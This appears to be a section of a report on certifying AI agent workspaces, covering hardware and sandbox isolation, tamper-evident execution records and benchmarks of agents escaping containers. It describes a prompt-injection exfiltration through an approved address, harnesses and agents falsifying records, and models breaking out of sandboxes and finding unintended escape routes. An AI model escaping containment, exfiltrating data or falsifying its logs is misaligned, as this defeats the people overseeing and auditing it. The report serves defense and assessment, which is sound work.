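Researchers have broken several of these protections since 2025. In October of that year, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing under $1,000. It recovered secrets from protected machines on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could produce a valid-looking report for an unprotected machine.

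TEE.fail requires physical access, which Airlock and KNOX both exclude from their threat models. This exclusion is a problem for a workspace on rented servers, because the company that operates the host usually controls the building too. A claim that "the cloud provider cannot read the workspace" would mean only that the provider's software and remote staff cannot read it. To cover people who can touch the machine, the assessor would need other evidence, such as locks, cameras and staff procedures.

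Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a hostile host interfere with programs running in a protected machine. AMD has issued a fix. A certificate should therefore state the processor model and the minimum firmware version, and whoever checks an attestation report should reject any older firmware.

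The software around the processor can also fail. In October 2025, Trail of Bits disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a common form of disk encryption. Someone with access to the storage disks could extract and modify data. The flaw was in how these systems protected their disks, not in how the processor protected memory. This matters for execution records because they are stored on disk most of the time.

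### How vendors combine the layers

NVIDIA publishes a reference design for agent workspaces with two phases. Phase I is a managed virtual machine with a company login, a list of approved network destinations, and human review before an agent writes to important business systems. Phase II adds OpenShell, a sandbox and policy system inside the workspace, along with signed policies and a proxy that holds credentials. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* sets out what would still work after successive levels of compromise, which few vendors do:

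| What has been taken over | What remains in Phase I | What Phase II adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example by prompt injection | Network list, human review of writes, logs | Sandbox rules, credential proxy, a policy check on each call |
| The agent's process | Process limits, network list | Limits on system calls, credential proxy |
| The virtual machine's operating system | Detection from outside, a kill switch, rebuilding the machine, revoking the user's login | Protection against tampering with policies; secrets stay safe if the proxy runs in a suitable place |
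| The hypervisor | Outside the design's scope | Outside the design's scope |

In the third row, Phase I relies mostly on detecting the problem and responding to it. Phase II can do better, but only if the firm hosts the credential proxy where an agent with full control of the virtual machine cannot reach the proxy's secrets. Two firms could therefore both truthfully say they use the Phase II design while only one of them passes a requirement about stolen credentials. NVIDIA lists trusted execution environments and network cards with their own processors as optional additions. The cards could enforce the network rules separately from the host.

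*How we contain Claude across products* describes a different isolation layer for each of three Anthropic products. The chat service runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files after each session. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's own computer under operating-system rules that allow writing only in the project folder and block network access by default. Claude Cowork, for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

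Human approval did not work well as a boundary. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention as they received more. The operating-system sandbox cut requests by 84%. Anthropic argues that a boundary should be stronger when users cannot judge what an agent is about to do, which is why it gave office workers the virtual machine.

The failures Anthropic reports mostly left the main barriers intact. Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so a malicious project could run code before the user had agreed to anything. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from a legitimate user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Only limits on file and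 network access would have stopped it. Companies using Cowork discovered that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

Anthropic found that its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp were dependable while its own additions failed, and it advises particular care with custom components. An assessor could therefore reasonably spend most of the inspection time on a firm's home-made proxies and start-up scripts. But Anthropic's experience covers only what went wrong in its own products up to the time of writing. The Trail of Bits trial suggests that agents with strong hacking skills can defeat standard virtual machines too, so years of reliable use are only limited evidence that a component will contain the next model.

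Choosing a product by the word "sandbox" is equally unreliable. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a comparison from Kudelski Security, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell, which use different layers of isolation. nono applies file and network rules through the host's kernel. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox run microVMs. OpenShell puts the agent and its supervisor in separate runtimes, such as two containers, and adds seccomp and Landlock rules around the agent. A kernel bug that would defeat nono might not compromise a microVM, but a badly chosen list of network destinations could undermine all four.

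TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a test of nono, Claude Code's sandbox and two of TNG's own products against six kinds of attack. None blocked all six, though each was better than no sandbox. Such results are also specific to the host they were obtained on. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker now offers its microVM sandboxes both on a developer's laptop and on servers that Docker manages. The commands look the same to the user, but Docker controls the host when the sandbox runs on its servers, so the certificate would need a different threat model.

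### Leaving through an approved route

An agent can move data across a boundary without breaking it if something it is allowed to use will carry the data. Egress control, which limits the outside destinations a workspace may contact, often relies on a list of approved addresses. Anthropic learned the weakness of such a list from an outside researcher. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list. Instructions planted in a user's file led Claude to upload other files to those servers, but into an attacker's account. The proxy let the traffic through because the address was approved.

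Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there. Its repaired proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the credential issued to that session. The first section's sample requirement for the firm with ten agents, that no agent can send data to a destination outside the approved list, would not have covered this attack. A better requirement would also restrict the account and the operation. At the model provider's address, agents could only send prompts, and only under the firm's account.

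Allowing or refusing particular kinds of web request requires software that can read the traffic. Sandlock uses a proxy for this, but programs in the sandbox must accept a certificate before the proxy can decrypt their encrypted connections. The proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including passwords, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Credentials are a second way around a boundary. Help Net Security notes that an agent with too many permissions still holds every key it was given, even inside a microVM. A credential proxy keeps the keys outside. In Docker Sandboxes, a proxy on the host adds the real key to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees it (Bisi, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Kits*). nono also keeps the real key from tools by giving them a stand-in.

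A proxy stops an agent from copying a key and using it elsewhere later, but the agent can still use the key through the proxy for anything the proxy permits. If the firm's repository key allows merging and the proxy forwards every request to the repository, an agent can merge code without ever seeing the key. To prevent this, the firm needs a key that can only write to one branch, or a proxy that refuses merges. Abdollahi and colleagues add that a service may accidentally reveal a key by repeating it in a reply, so the assessor should check replies as well as requests.

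The third way around isolation is through files that other software uses later. The firm's agents write to branches of the code repository, and a developer opens a branch on a laptop to review it. Editors and build tools run some project files automatically. A file that an agent planted could therefore run outside the workspace with the developer's permissions, even if every sandbox worked as designed. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many published attacks on coding agents to a related mistake, in which software approves a file or command by its name and then acts on something else.

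Commey built a system in which the agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, a separate program that works out exactly what a request would affect before deciding on it. The broker also requires approval before an agent writes files that other tools are known to run. Of the 74 attacks Commey tried, 66 succeeded against a list of permitted tools alone, and 56 succeeded after he added the kind of command sandbox that current agents use. Two succeeded against the broker, both by hiding a secret in traffic to an approved destination. This is another case of Lampson's problem of legitimate channels. The broker held another 14 attacks for a person to review. An assessor should hesitate to count those 14 as blocked, given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests.

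The added protection interfered with some work. The agent could complete 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. The broker took about 4 milliseconds per request, so speed was a smaller problem than compatibility. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defense and found eight flaws in the system in the process, so an independent team might find more.

Disconnecting the workspace from the internet removes many of these routes. OpenAI has moved to offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models, where it can supply copies of what the models need. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

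The firm cannot go fully offline, because its model runs at an outside provider and its customers write tickets. It could still have the package mirror fetch approved libraries before the week begins and then disconnect the mirror from the internet. An agent that needed a missing library would then have to wait for staff to add it.

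## How execution records can be made to reveal tampering

Isolation can keep agents away from the record store, but its administrators and anyone who steals their credentials can still reach it. The harness can also write incorrect records, and some agents falsified their own transcripts in July 2026. A reviewer therefore needs a way to check the records themselves.

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, lists auditability among ten principles for managing agents. It requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Under this principle, developers should record inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected, and deployers should make the log tamper-evident. The goal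 is sensible but too broad to test, because a record can meet one part of it and fail another. The principle also does not specify whether anyone besides the agent's own software should write the record.

### Four claims about a record

Suppose an agent discloses private code while answering a customer's ticket. The execution record could hide the disclosure in four ways, and an assessor should test for each separately.

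| Claim | How the record could fail | What cryptography contributes | What else the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unaltered | An intruder replaces the stored answer with a harmless one | Exposes the change | Keys and a recent hash that the intruder cannot reach |
| It is complete | The harness never records the answer | Exposes gaps in numbering, and lets a service demand a receipt before it acts | A second record, for example from the ticket system |
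| It is findable | The store holds the answer, but a search for the agent does not return it | Proves that a search returned everything in the index | A check that the index matches the log |
| It describes what really ran | The harness records a different answer from the one it sent | Identifies whose key signed the record | Evidence from the system where the action took effect |

Firms often conflate these claims. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six statements that firms commonly make. No log is literally tamper-proof, since an administrator can always wipe a disk, and cryptography can only ensure that someone will notice the tampering.

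### Hash chains

The following eight records, from two of the firm's agents, will serve as an example for several methods.

| Record | Agent | Step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Reads a ticket |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Reads a ticket |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Downloads a library |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Saves a package in the mirror's cache |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Reads the code |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | Answers the ticket |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | Writes a fix |
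| 8 | 2 | 4 | Runs the tests |

Tamper-evident records rely on hashes, as remote attestation does. The common SHA-256 hash function, H in the formulas below, produces 32 bytes from data of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash chain uses this to tie each record to all the earlier ones. If rᵢ is record number i, its hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. If an intruder changes r₆ to make the answer look harmless, h₆ changes. Since h₇ depends on h₆, and h₈ depends on h₇, they change as well. A reviewer who recalculates the chain and compares the result with the genuine h₈ will see the difference.

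The reviewer has to get the genuine h₈ from somewhere the intruder cannot reach. An intruder who controls the whole store can change r₆, recalculate h₆, h₇ and h₈, and leave a consistent chain. Recalculating the hashes for all of the week's 100,800 records would take an ordinary computer about a second. A firm's statement that it keeps a hash chain therefore provides little assurance unless the firm also uses a secret key or gives some of the hashes to an outsider.

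### Keys that the recorder erases

The recorder can use a secret key to add a tag to each hash, and nobody without the key can produce that tag. But the recorder must keep the key to tag the next record, so an intruder who takes over the recorder also gets the key and could retag the whole week's records.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap method of protecting the entries made before such a takeover. It replaces the key after every entry. In simplified form:

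1. The firm creates a first key, k₁, and gives a copy to a verifier outside the workspace.
2. The recorder tags record i with key kᵢ.
3. The recorder calculates the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).
4. The recorder erases kᵢ.

Anyone with a key can calculate later keys, but nobody can run H backwards to recover earlier ones. An intruder who takes over after record 60,000 finds only the key for record 60,001, so cannot forge a tag for any earlier record. The verifier can start from k₁ and check every tag. The method also encrypts the entries, so the intruder cannot read the earlier ones. Cryptographers call such a log forward-secure.

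The intruder can still forge everything from record 60,001 onwards. The erasure also has to be thorough, since a backup or virtual machine snapshot could preserve an old key. The verifier holds k₁, so it could forge the entire log. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents schemes that let anyone check a log without being able to forge one. The schemes are also meant to prevent an intruder from selectively deleting earlier entries. Public checking would let customers verify the firm's workspace records without having to trust each other with a secret.

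### Merkle trees

Checking a single record in a hash chain can be slow. To check r₆ against the hash of the millionth record, a reviewer would have to calculate almost a million hashes. A Merkle tree reduces this to about 20. The log software Trillian uses such a tree, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. For the eight records, the recorder builds it in four steps:

1. Hash each record, which gives a₁ to a₈.
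2. Hash neighbouring pairs: b₁ = H(a₁, a₂), b₂ = H(a₃, a₄), b₃ = H(a₅, a₆) and b₄ = H(a₇, a₈).
3. Hash the pairs of those: c₁ = H(b₁, b₂) and c₂ = H(b₃, b₄).
4. Hash the last two to get the root, H(c₁, c₂).

A change to any record changes every hash above it, including the root.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular record is in the tree. For r₆, the store sends a₅, b₄ and c₁. The reviewer hashes r₆ to get a₆, combines it with a₅ to get b₃, combines that with b₄ to get c₂, and combines that with c₁ to compute a root. If it matches one the reviewer already trusts, r₆ is in the log unchanged. The reviewer never sees the other seven records, which is useful when they contain other customers' data.

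Each additional level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one 32-byte hash to the inclusion proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so an inclusion proof takes 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. The ten agents would need more than ten weeks to make 1,048,576 calls.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H(c₁, b₃), when the log had six records. The store now sends c₁, b₃ and b₄. The auditor combines c₁ and b₃ to reproduce the old root, then calculates H(c₁, H(b₃, b₄)) to reproduce the current one. Both results can match only if the first six records are unchanged.

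Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, define tamper evidence by these two kinds of proof. They assume that nobody trusts the machine keeping the log, and that auditors regularly require it to prove that it has kept the log correctly. The proofs add little if nobody requests them. In benchmarks, their implementation processed more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second. The ten agents produce one record every six seconds, so a firm would have little reason to object that the proofs are too slow.

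### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

An intruder who deletes the newest records can defeat all of these methods. If r₇ and r₈ are deleted, the chain up to r₆ still passes verification, because no hash depends on later records. The remaining six records also form a valid Merkle tree. Replacing the keys prevents the intruder from adding new records in place of the deleted ones, because the recorder has erased the keys for those positions, but the log can still end at r₆ as if the machine had crashed.

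The remedy is an *anchor*, which is a copy of the latest root and the number of records, held by somebody outside the workspace. If the anchor's count is eight, a store with six records cannot produce a matching consistency proof. The outsider learns how many records there are, but not what they contain.

The interval between anchors determines how many records an intruder can remove unnoticed. The ten agents together make ten calls a minute, so an hourly anchor would leave up to 600 records exposed and a one-minute anchor about ten. A week of one-minute anchors takes up only about 400 kilobytes. Airlock's outside ledger gives stronger protection for network connections, because it has to acknowledge each connection before the connection opens.

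Whoever holds the anchor has to be independent of whoever runs the store. If the two administrators with the key to the record store also control the anchor, it offers no protection against them. A customer, the assessor or a public timestamping service would be a better choice.

A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different customer. Each customer's proofs would verify, but the two versions would have different roots. Customers can detect this by comparing their roots with each other or by checking them against a single published list.

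### Proving that a search returned everything

A reviewer investigating agent 1 will query the store for everything that agent did, rather than read all 100,800 records. A dishonest store could return records 1, 3 and 6 but omit record 4, in which the agent saved a package in the shared cache. The three returned records would still have valid inclusion proofs, and the log itself would be intact.

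Sequence numbers expose this omission. If the recorder numbers each agent's steps and includes the number in the hashed data, the reviewer sees steps 1, 2 and 4 and knows that step 3 is missing. If the store instead leaves out record 6, which holds step 4, the remaining steps run from 1 to 3 without a gap. The recorder therefore needs to end each session with a record that gives the number of steps. It should also number the sessions, or the store could hide a whole session.

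An authenticated index can prove that search results are complete. It is a second Merkle tree with entries sorted by agent, session and step. Here the order is records 1, 3, 4 and 6 for agent 1, followed by 2, 5, 7 and 8 for agent 2. For a search on agent 1, the store returns the first five entries with proofs of their positions. The fifth belongs to agent 2, so a sorted index can contain no more entries for agent 1. The index can also prove that a record is absent. If a reviewer asks for step 5 by agent 1, the store shows that step 4 by agent 1 and step 1 by agent 2 are adjacent.

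The proof covers only the index, which may omit a record or be sorted wrongly. To rule this out, an auditor has to rebuild the index from the full log and compare the roots. One trusted auditor can do this for everyone. The index should also preserve its past versions, so that a firm cannot quietly add a missing entry after an investigation begins. Crosby and Wallach, in *Super-Efficient Aggregating History-Independent Persistent Authenticated Dictionaries*, describe structures that can answer queries on earlier versions, even on an untrusted server.

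An index is also only as reliable as the names in it. The recorder should identify an agent by its credential, because an agent that supplies its own name can file its actions under another agent's name. This is another reason to give each agent its own credential.

### Who writes and signs the record

A signature shows which key signed a record. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, acknowledges that a valid signature does not guarantee truthful contents. It also warns that an agent which controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries, and that anyone who steals the signing key can forge records that nobody could distinguish from genuine ones.

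The agent must therefore not hold the key or be able to request a signature on text of its choice. A hardware security module can keep the key from leaving the device, but it will sign whatever the recorder submits, so the recorder also needs its own protected environment. Remote attestation could then show a customer which recorder software had loaded.

The harness, the software that runs the agent, usually writes the execution record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made it falsify its record while running. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs, because the harness calculated the hashes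 after falsifying the record.

Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls and gave no sign that any were missing.

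Without independent evidence to check a record against, even careful readers often miss tampering or flag records that are intact. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to identify the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. The people, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

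### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Dai and colleagues had much more success when they added a second recorder outside the harness's control. Any harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they placed the recorder at both points, where it logged all messages to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared this log with the harness's own record. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or altered anything that appeared only in its own record.

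In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 original records. Fixing the rules first matters because the program needs exceptions for text that a harness legitimately adds. In an earlier test, using only the exceptions planned in advance, the program raised false alarms on 37 of 115 original records. After the researchers read the records and added exceptions, it raised only one false alarm.

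In another test, an AI model that had been given the rules tried to insert a false entry that the program would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A repaired version of the program caught all 50 attempts in the next round, although it raised false alarms on 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

In the hardest case, tested in 14 runs, the researchers had the harness change any failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false results. The log of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result, because each failing test program had ended with an error code. Evidence of what ran has to come from where the action took effect.

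These tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, so the experiments do not show how well the comparison works over a week. The approach also cannot fully check the final tool output of a run. That output never goes back to the model, so the outside recorder captures only whether the program reported an error.

The firm could get some of the records it needs from existing systems. The repository server, ticket system and package mirror can each log what the agents did there, and the model provider may keep copies of the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their own log exactly. An administrator who wanted to hide an action would then have to falsify several records, including some that the firm does not control.

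### Why a verified log may leave a claim undecided

Zhao proves that signing cannot replace the second account. Two different weeks can leave the same harness log. In one, the agents send three answers, all with approval. In the other, they also send a fourth without approval, and the harness omits it from the log. Any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict for both weeks, so it cannot reliably establish that every answer had approval. Signatures, hash chains and anchors of the log do not help, because they cover the same three entries in both cases.

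To make a claim checkable, Zhao requires a firm to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One authenticated violation contradicts a claim about every action, but supporting such a claim requires evidence that no action went unrecorded.

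Zhao's main example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email. The testable version of this claim covers emails with attachments sent in March, and requires prior approval for the specific recipient and attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the authorisation server's complete log contains no approval, which contradicts the claim. In another case, the agent's signed log contains three emails while the mail server shows four. The fourth remains undecidable because a person could have sent it from the same account.

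The third verdict would be valuable in certification, where an assessor may be tempted to pass a requirement because nothing contradicts it. But Zhao constructed the example for teaching and has not tested the method on real records. The proofs also assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The 14 invented sentences in Dai and colleagues' experiment show that an assessor cannot rely on that assumption.

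### Recording an action before it happens

A second record reveals omissions after they happen. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes preventing them by separating four roles. A planner, which includes the model, proposes an action, and a gateway allows or refuses it. The effector alone holds the credentials needed to make changes. Before making a change, it must send an entry to the fourth role, the recorder, and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If only the effector has those credentials and the recorder's signing key is safe, every change inside the system's declared boundary has an entry.

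They also prove an upper limit on the chance that an execution passes their checks although it broke one of the rules. Leaving out some multipliers, it is

chance ≤ forged signature + hash collision + missing entry + undeclared input + clock error

The forgery and collision terms are negligible with modern cryptography, so the limit depends almost entirely on the last three terms, which reflect how well the firm runs its system. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate them. The formula does not cover theft of the recorder's key, because the proof assumes it cannot happen. The result is most useful to an assessor as a list of what to inspect, starting with whether any other program has credentials that only the effector should hold.

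The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. At one execution per call, that would delay each of the ten agents by less than half a minute over the week. The prototype rejected every deliberately altered record and every attempt to bypass the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each kind. Rhodes and Kang, who work for a company that develops the system, point out that its design guarantees these rejections, so the trials only confirm that the mechanism works. A valid execution may still be harmful if the firm authorised something harmful.

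If an action is recorded in advance and the machine crashes after the acknowledgement but before the action, the log contains an action that never happened, so the recorder needs another entry for the outcome. Some products do not let outside software pause an action. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes that each record state whether the control system could stop the action or was only notified of it afterwards. A reviewer would otherwise give both kinds of record the same weight.

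### A common format for agent records

The IETF draft would give records from different vendors a shared structure, which would help an assessor who has to compare several products. It has separate entry types for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, and a signed envelope for the whole record. Another field names the software that made the recording, so a reviewer can see whether it was the agent's own.

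The draft requires an identifier for each session but makes entry identifiers, timestamps and the links between tool calls and their results optional, so it would not by itself give the firm an indexed record. Birkholz and colleagues kept them optional in an August 2026 revision. The required fields distinguish ten agents running the same model only by their sessions. A certificate could use the format, but would need to make entry identifiers, timestamps and links compulsory and add sequence numbers.

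The envelope's signature does not cover its summary, which contains the session identifier and times, so somebody could change the summary and leave the signature valid. If the firm built its index from the summaries, an intact record could end up under the wrong session. The index should take the identifier from the signed part.

The draft by Birkholz and colleagues allows signing at the end of a conversation or at defined checkpoints, and nobody can detect changes made before the signature. A firm that signed once a week would leave up to seven days of records open to alteration. The times in a record are also only the signer's claim unless an outside service confirms them. At an IETF meeting, the draft's promoters advertised "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior", a stronger claim than the draft's security section supports.

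### Privacy, storage and retention

A complete record also contains sensitive data. Prompts and tool results can include customers' names, passwords and private code, and an agent's reasoning may contain guesses about a person's health or politics. Birkholz and colleagues recommend configurable rules for removing such data, and a log of who reads the records. Some providers encrypt the model's reasoning, so the firm can review it only with the provider's help.

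A Merkle tree lets a firm remove data while keeping the records tamper-evident. The firm can delete the content of r₆ and keep its hash, a₆. Every other proof will still work, and a reviewer can see that a record once existed there. The recorder should include a random value when it first hashes the content, and the firm should delete this value too. Otherwise somebody could guess a short item, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess by hashing it. If a single signature covers a whole session, removing one entry invalidates it. Slides from a later IETF meeting describe an extension for removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the session.

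An administrator could misuse the deletion process to remove evidence of an agent's misconduct, so each deletion needs its own record of who approved it and why. A reviewer should be able to compare the number of deletions with the number of approvals.

Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Rhodes and Kang report that eight events compress to about 1.1 kilobytes, so a week's 100,800 events would take about 14 megabytes. Tool results and other inputs could make this ten to a hundred times larger, or up to about 1.4 gigabytes. A second writer adds to the total. In Dai and colleagues' test, the outside log needed about 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

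Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, which would satisfy the most common legal and industry minimum. Privacy rules may require the firm to delete personal data sooner. In that case, it can delete the content and keep the hashes, which are enough to show that nobody has changed the remaining records. The firm has to keep the anchors and the keys for checking signatures as long as it keeps the records. If it discards them when the six-month certificate expires, a customer who discovers a leak in the eighth month will have records but no way to verify them.

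## Experiments on whether agents can break out

A firm can use execution records to detect a breakout after it has happened. To judge the risk beforehand, researchers put an agent in a workspace and observe whether it gets out. In some experiments, they tell the agent to escape, which tests its ability. In others, they give it an ordinary task and measure its inclination, meaning how often it crosses a boundary without being asked. The most detailed public evidence on ability is about containers.

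### How SandboxEscapeBench works

SandboxEscapeBench is a set of 18 public scenarios in which an agent tries to escape from a container. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released it in March 2026. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. The container runs inside a virtual machine, and a file in the virtual machine contains a secret phrase. An agent succeeds if it reads the file and submits the exact phrase. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers can study breakouts without endangering their own systems.

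The agent can run any command inside the container. Its instructions tell it to escape, but not how. Each scenario contains a deliberate weakness copied from a documented one:

- Four scenarios concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers.
- Eight concern the runtime, which starts containers and sets their privileges.
- Six concern the kernel.

Some of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs. Others are bugs that developers have fixed in newer versions. A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others did the same independently. The ratings for each scenario differed by at most two points.

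SandboxEscapeBench leaves out flaws in the applications that run in containers, attacks on hardware, escapes from the hypervisor, and attempts to persuade human operators. It also includes no previously unknown flaws, and nobody monitors the agent or tries to stop it during the tests. The package mirror at the firm with ten agents is an application, so a score on the benchmark would not show whether an agent could get out through it.

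### Results by difficulty

Marchand and colleagues ran nine models five times on each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run. They later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a breakout for two models from each round of testing.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Kind of weakness | Time a professional would need | GPT-5, 2.5 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5 million | GPT-5.5, 100 million | Claude Mythos Preview, 100 million |
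|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious misconfiguration | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | Weakness with a well-known technique | 10–30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | Weakness that needs specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | Complex flaw that needs research | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
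| 5 | 3 | Kernel or runtime flaw that needs deep understanding | 1–2 hours | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

In the original round, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped every time from the six easiest scenarios. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that the kinds of mistakes in these scenarios easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built test systems. Smaller models escaped much less often, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 18% of its runs. Opus 4.5's 14% escape rate at level 5 comes from two successes in the full results, although the paper's main text reports none above level 3.

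The agents also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, even though security specialists had built the environment specifically to test breakouts. Two went through default login settings in the surrounding virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the planted one. The researchers closed these routes during development.

Success depended heavily on how many tokens the agent used. Averaged over the scenarios, each tenfold increase raised the success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points. Many runs in the original round cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many attempts. Not every scenario followed the average pattern. In one, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent needed to do a minimum amount of work. In another, the successful runs ranged from short to very long, so luck probably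 played a larger part. An assessor therefore can't replace a few long runs with many short ones.

In a separate test, the researchers told two models which weakness to look for. Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios roughly doubled, while GPT-5 gained little except at small budgets. An agent in a real workspace might get the same help from a published security notice.

### How quickly the scores went out of date

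Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview broke out of every scenario at least once, and in 76 of its 90 runs (84%). Its budget was 40 times larger than Opus 4.5's, which accounts for part of the difference between the two models. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had the same budget as Mythos Preview and escaped in 66% and 64% of runs, so Mythos Preview must also have been more capable.

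In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the environment stopped responding after the agent tried to break out, so no run ended with the agent confined in a working sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. That is fair for a benchmark of breakouts, but an assessor should report crashes separately. Among the newer models, 18 of the 75 crashes made the outer virtual machine unresponsive, so the agents had affected something outside the container. In a firm's workspace, a crash like that could interrupt other work.

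The public scenarios can no longer measure how much better the next model is at breaking out. A certificate that cites a breakout score should give the model, the token budget and the date.

### Tests of the models of autumn 2026

Newer tests use flaws nobody had reported before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes an internal evaluation called Sandbox Bench. Its 22 challenges use software similar to what OpenAI puts around its agents, and all but one involve a previously unknown vulnerability. The model gets the source code and must recover a protected phrase.

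GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 challenges, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra defeated four of five runtimes, five of fourteen programs that read file formats, and one of three egress proxies. OpenAI points out that its security also relies on the containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines that surround this software. A firm whose proxy is the only barrier between its agents and the internet would have no such protection if an agent defeated the proxy.

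OpenAI also gave Astra much longer to attack widely used products. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while human experts supervised it without contributing ideas. It took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a test version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. A container depends on its host's kernel, so a flaw that allows this could defeat even a perfectly configured container.

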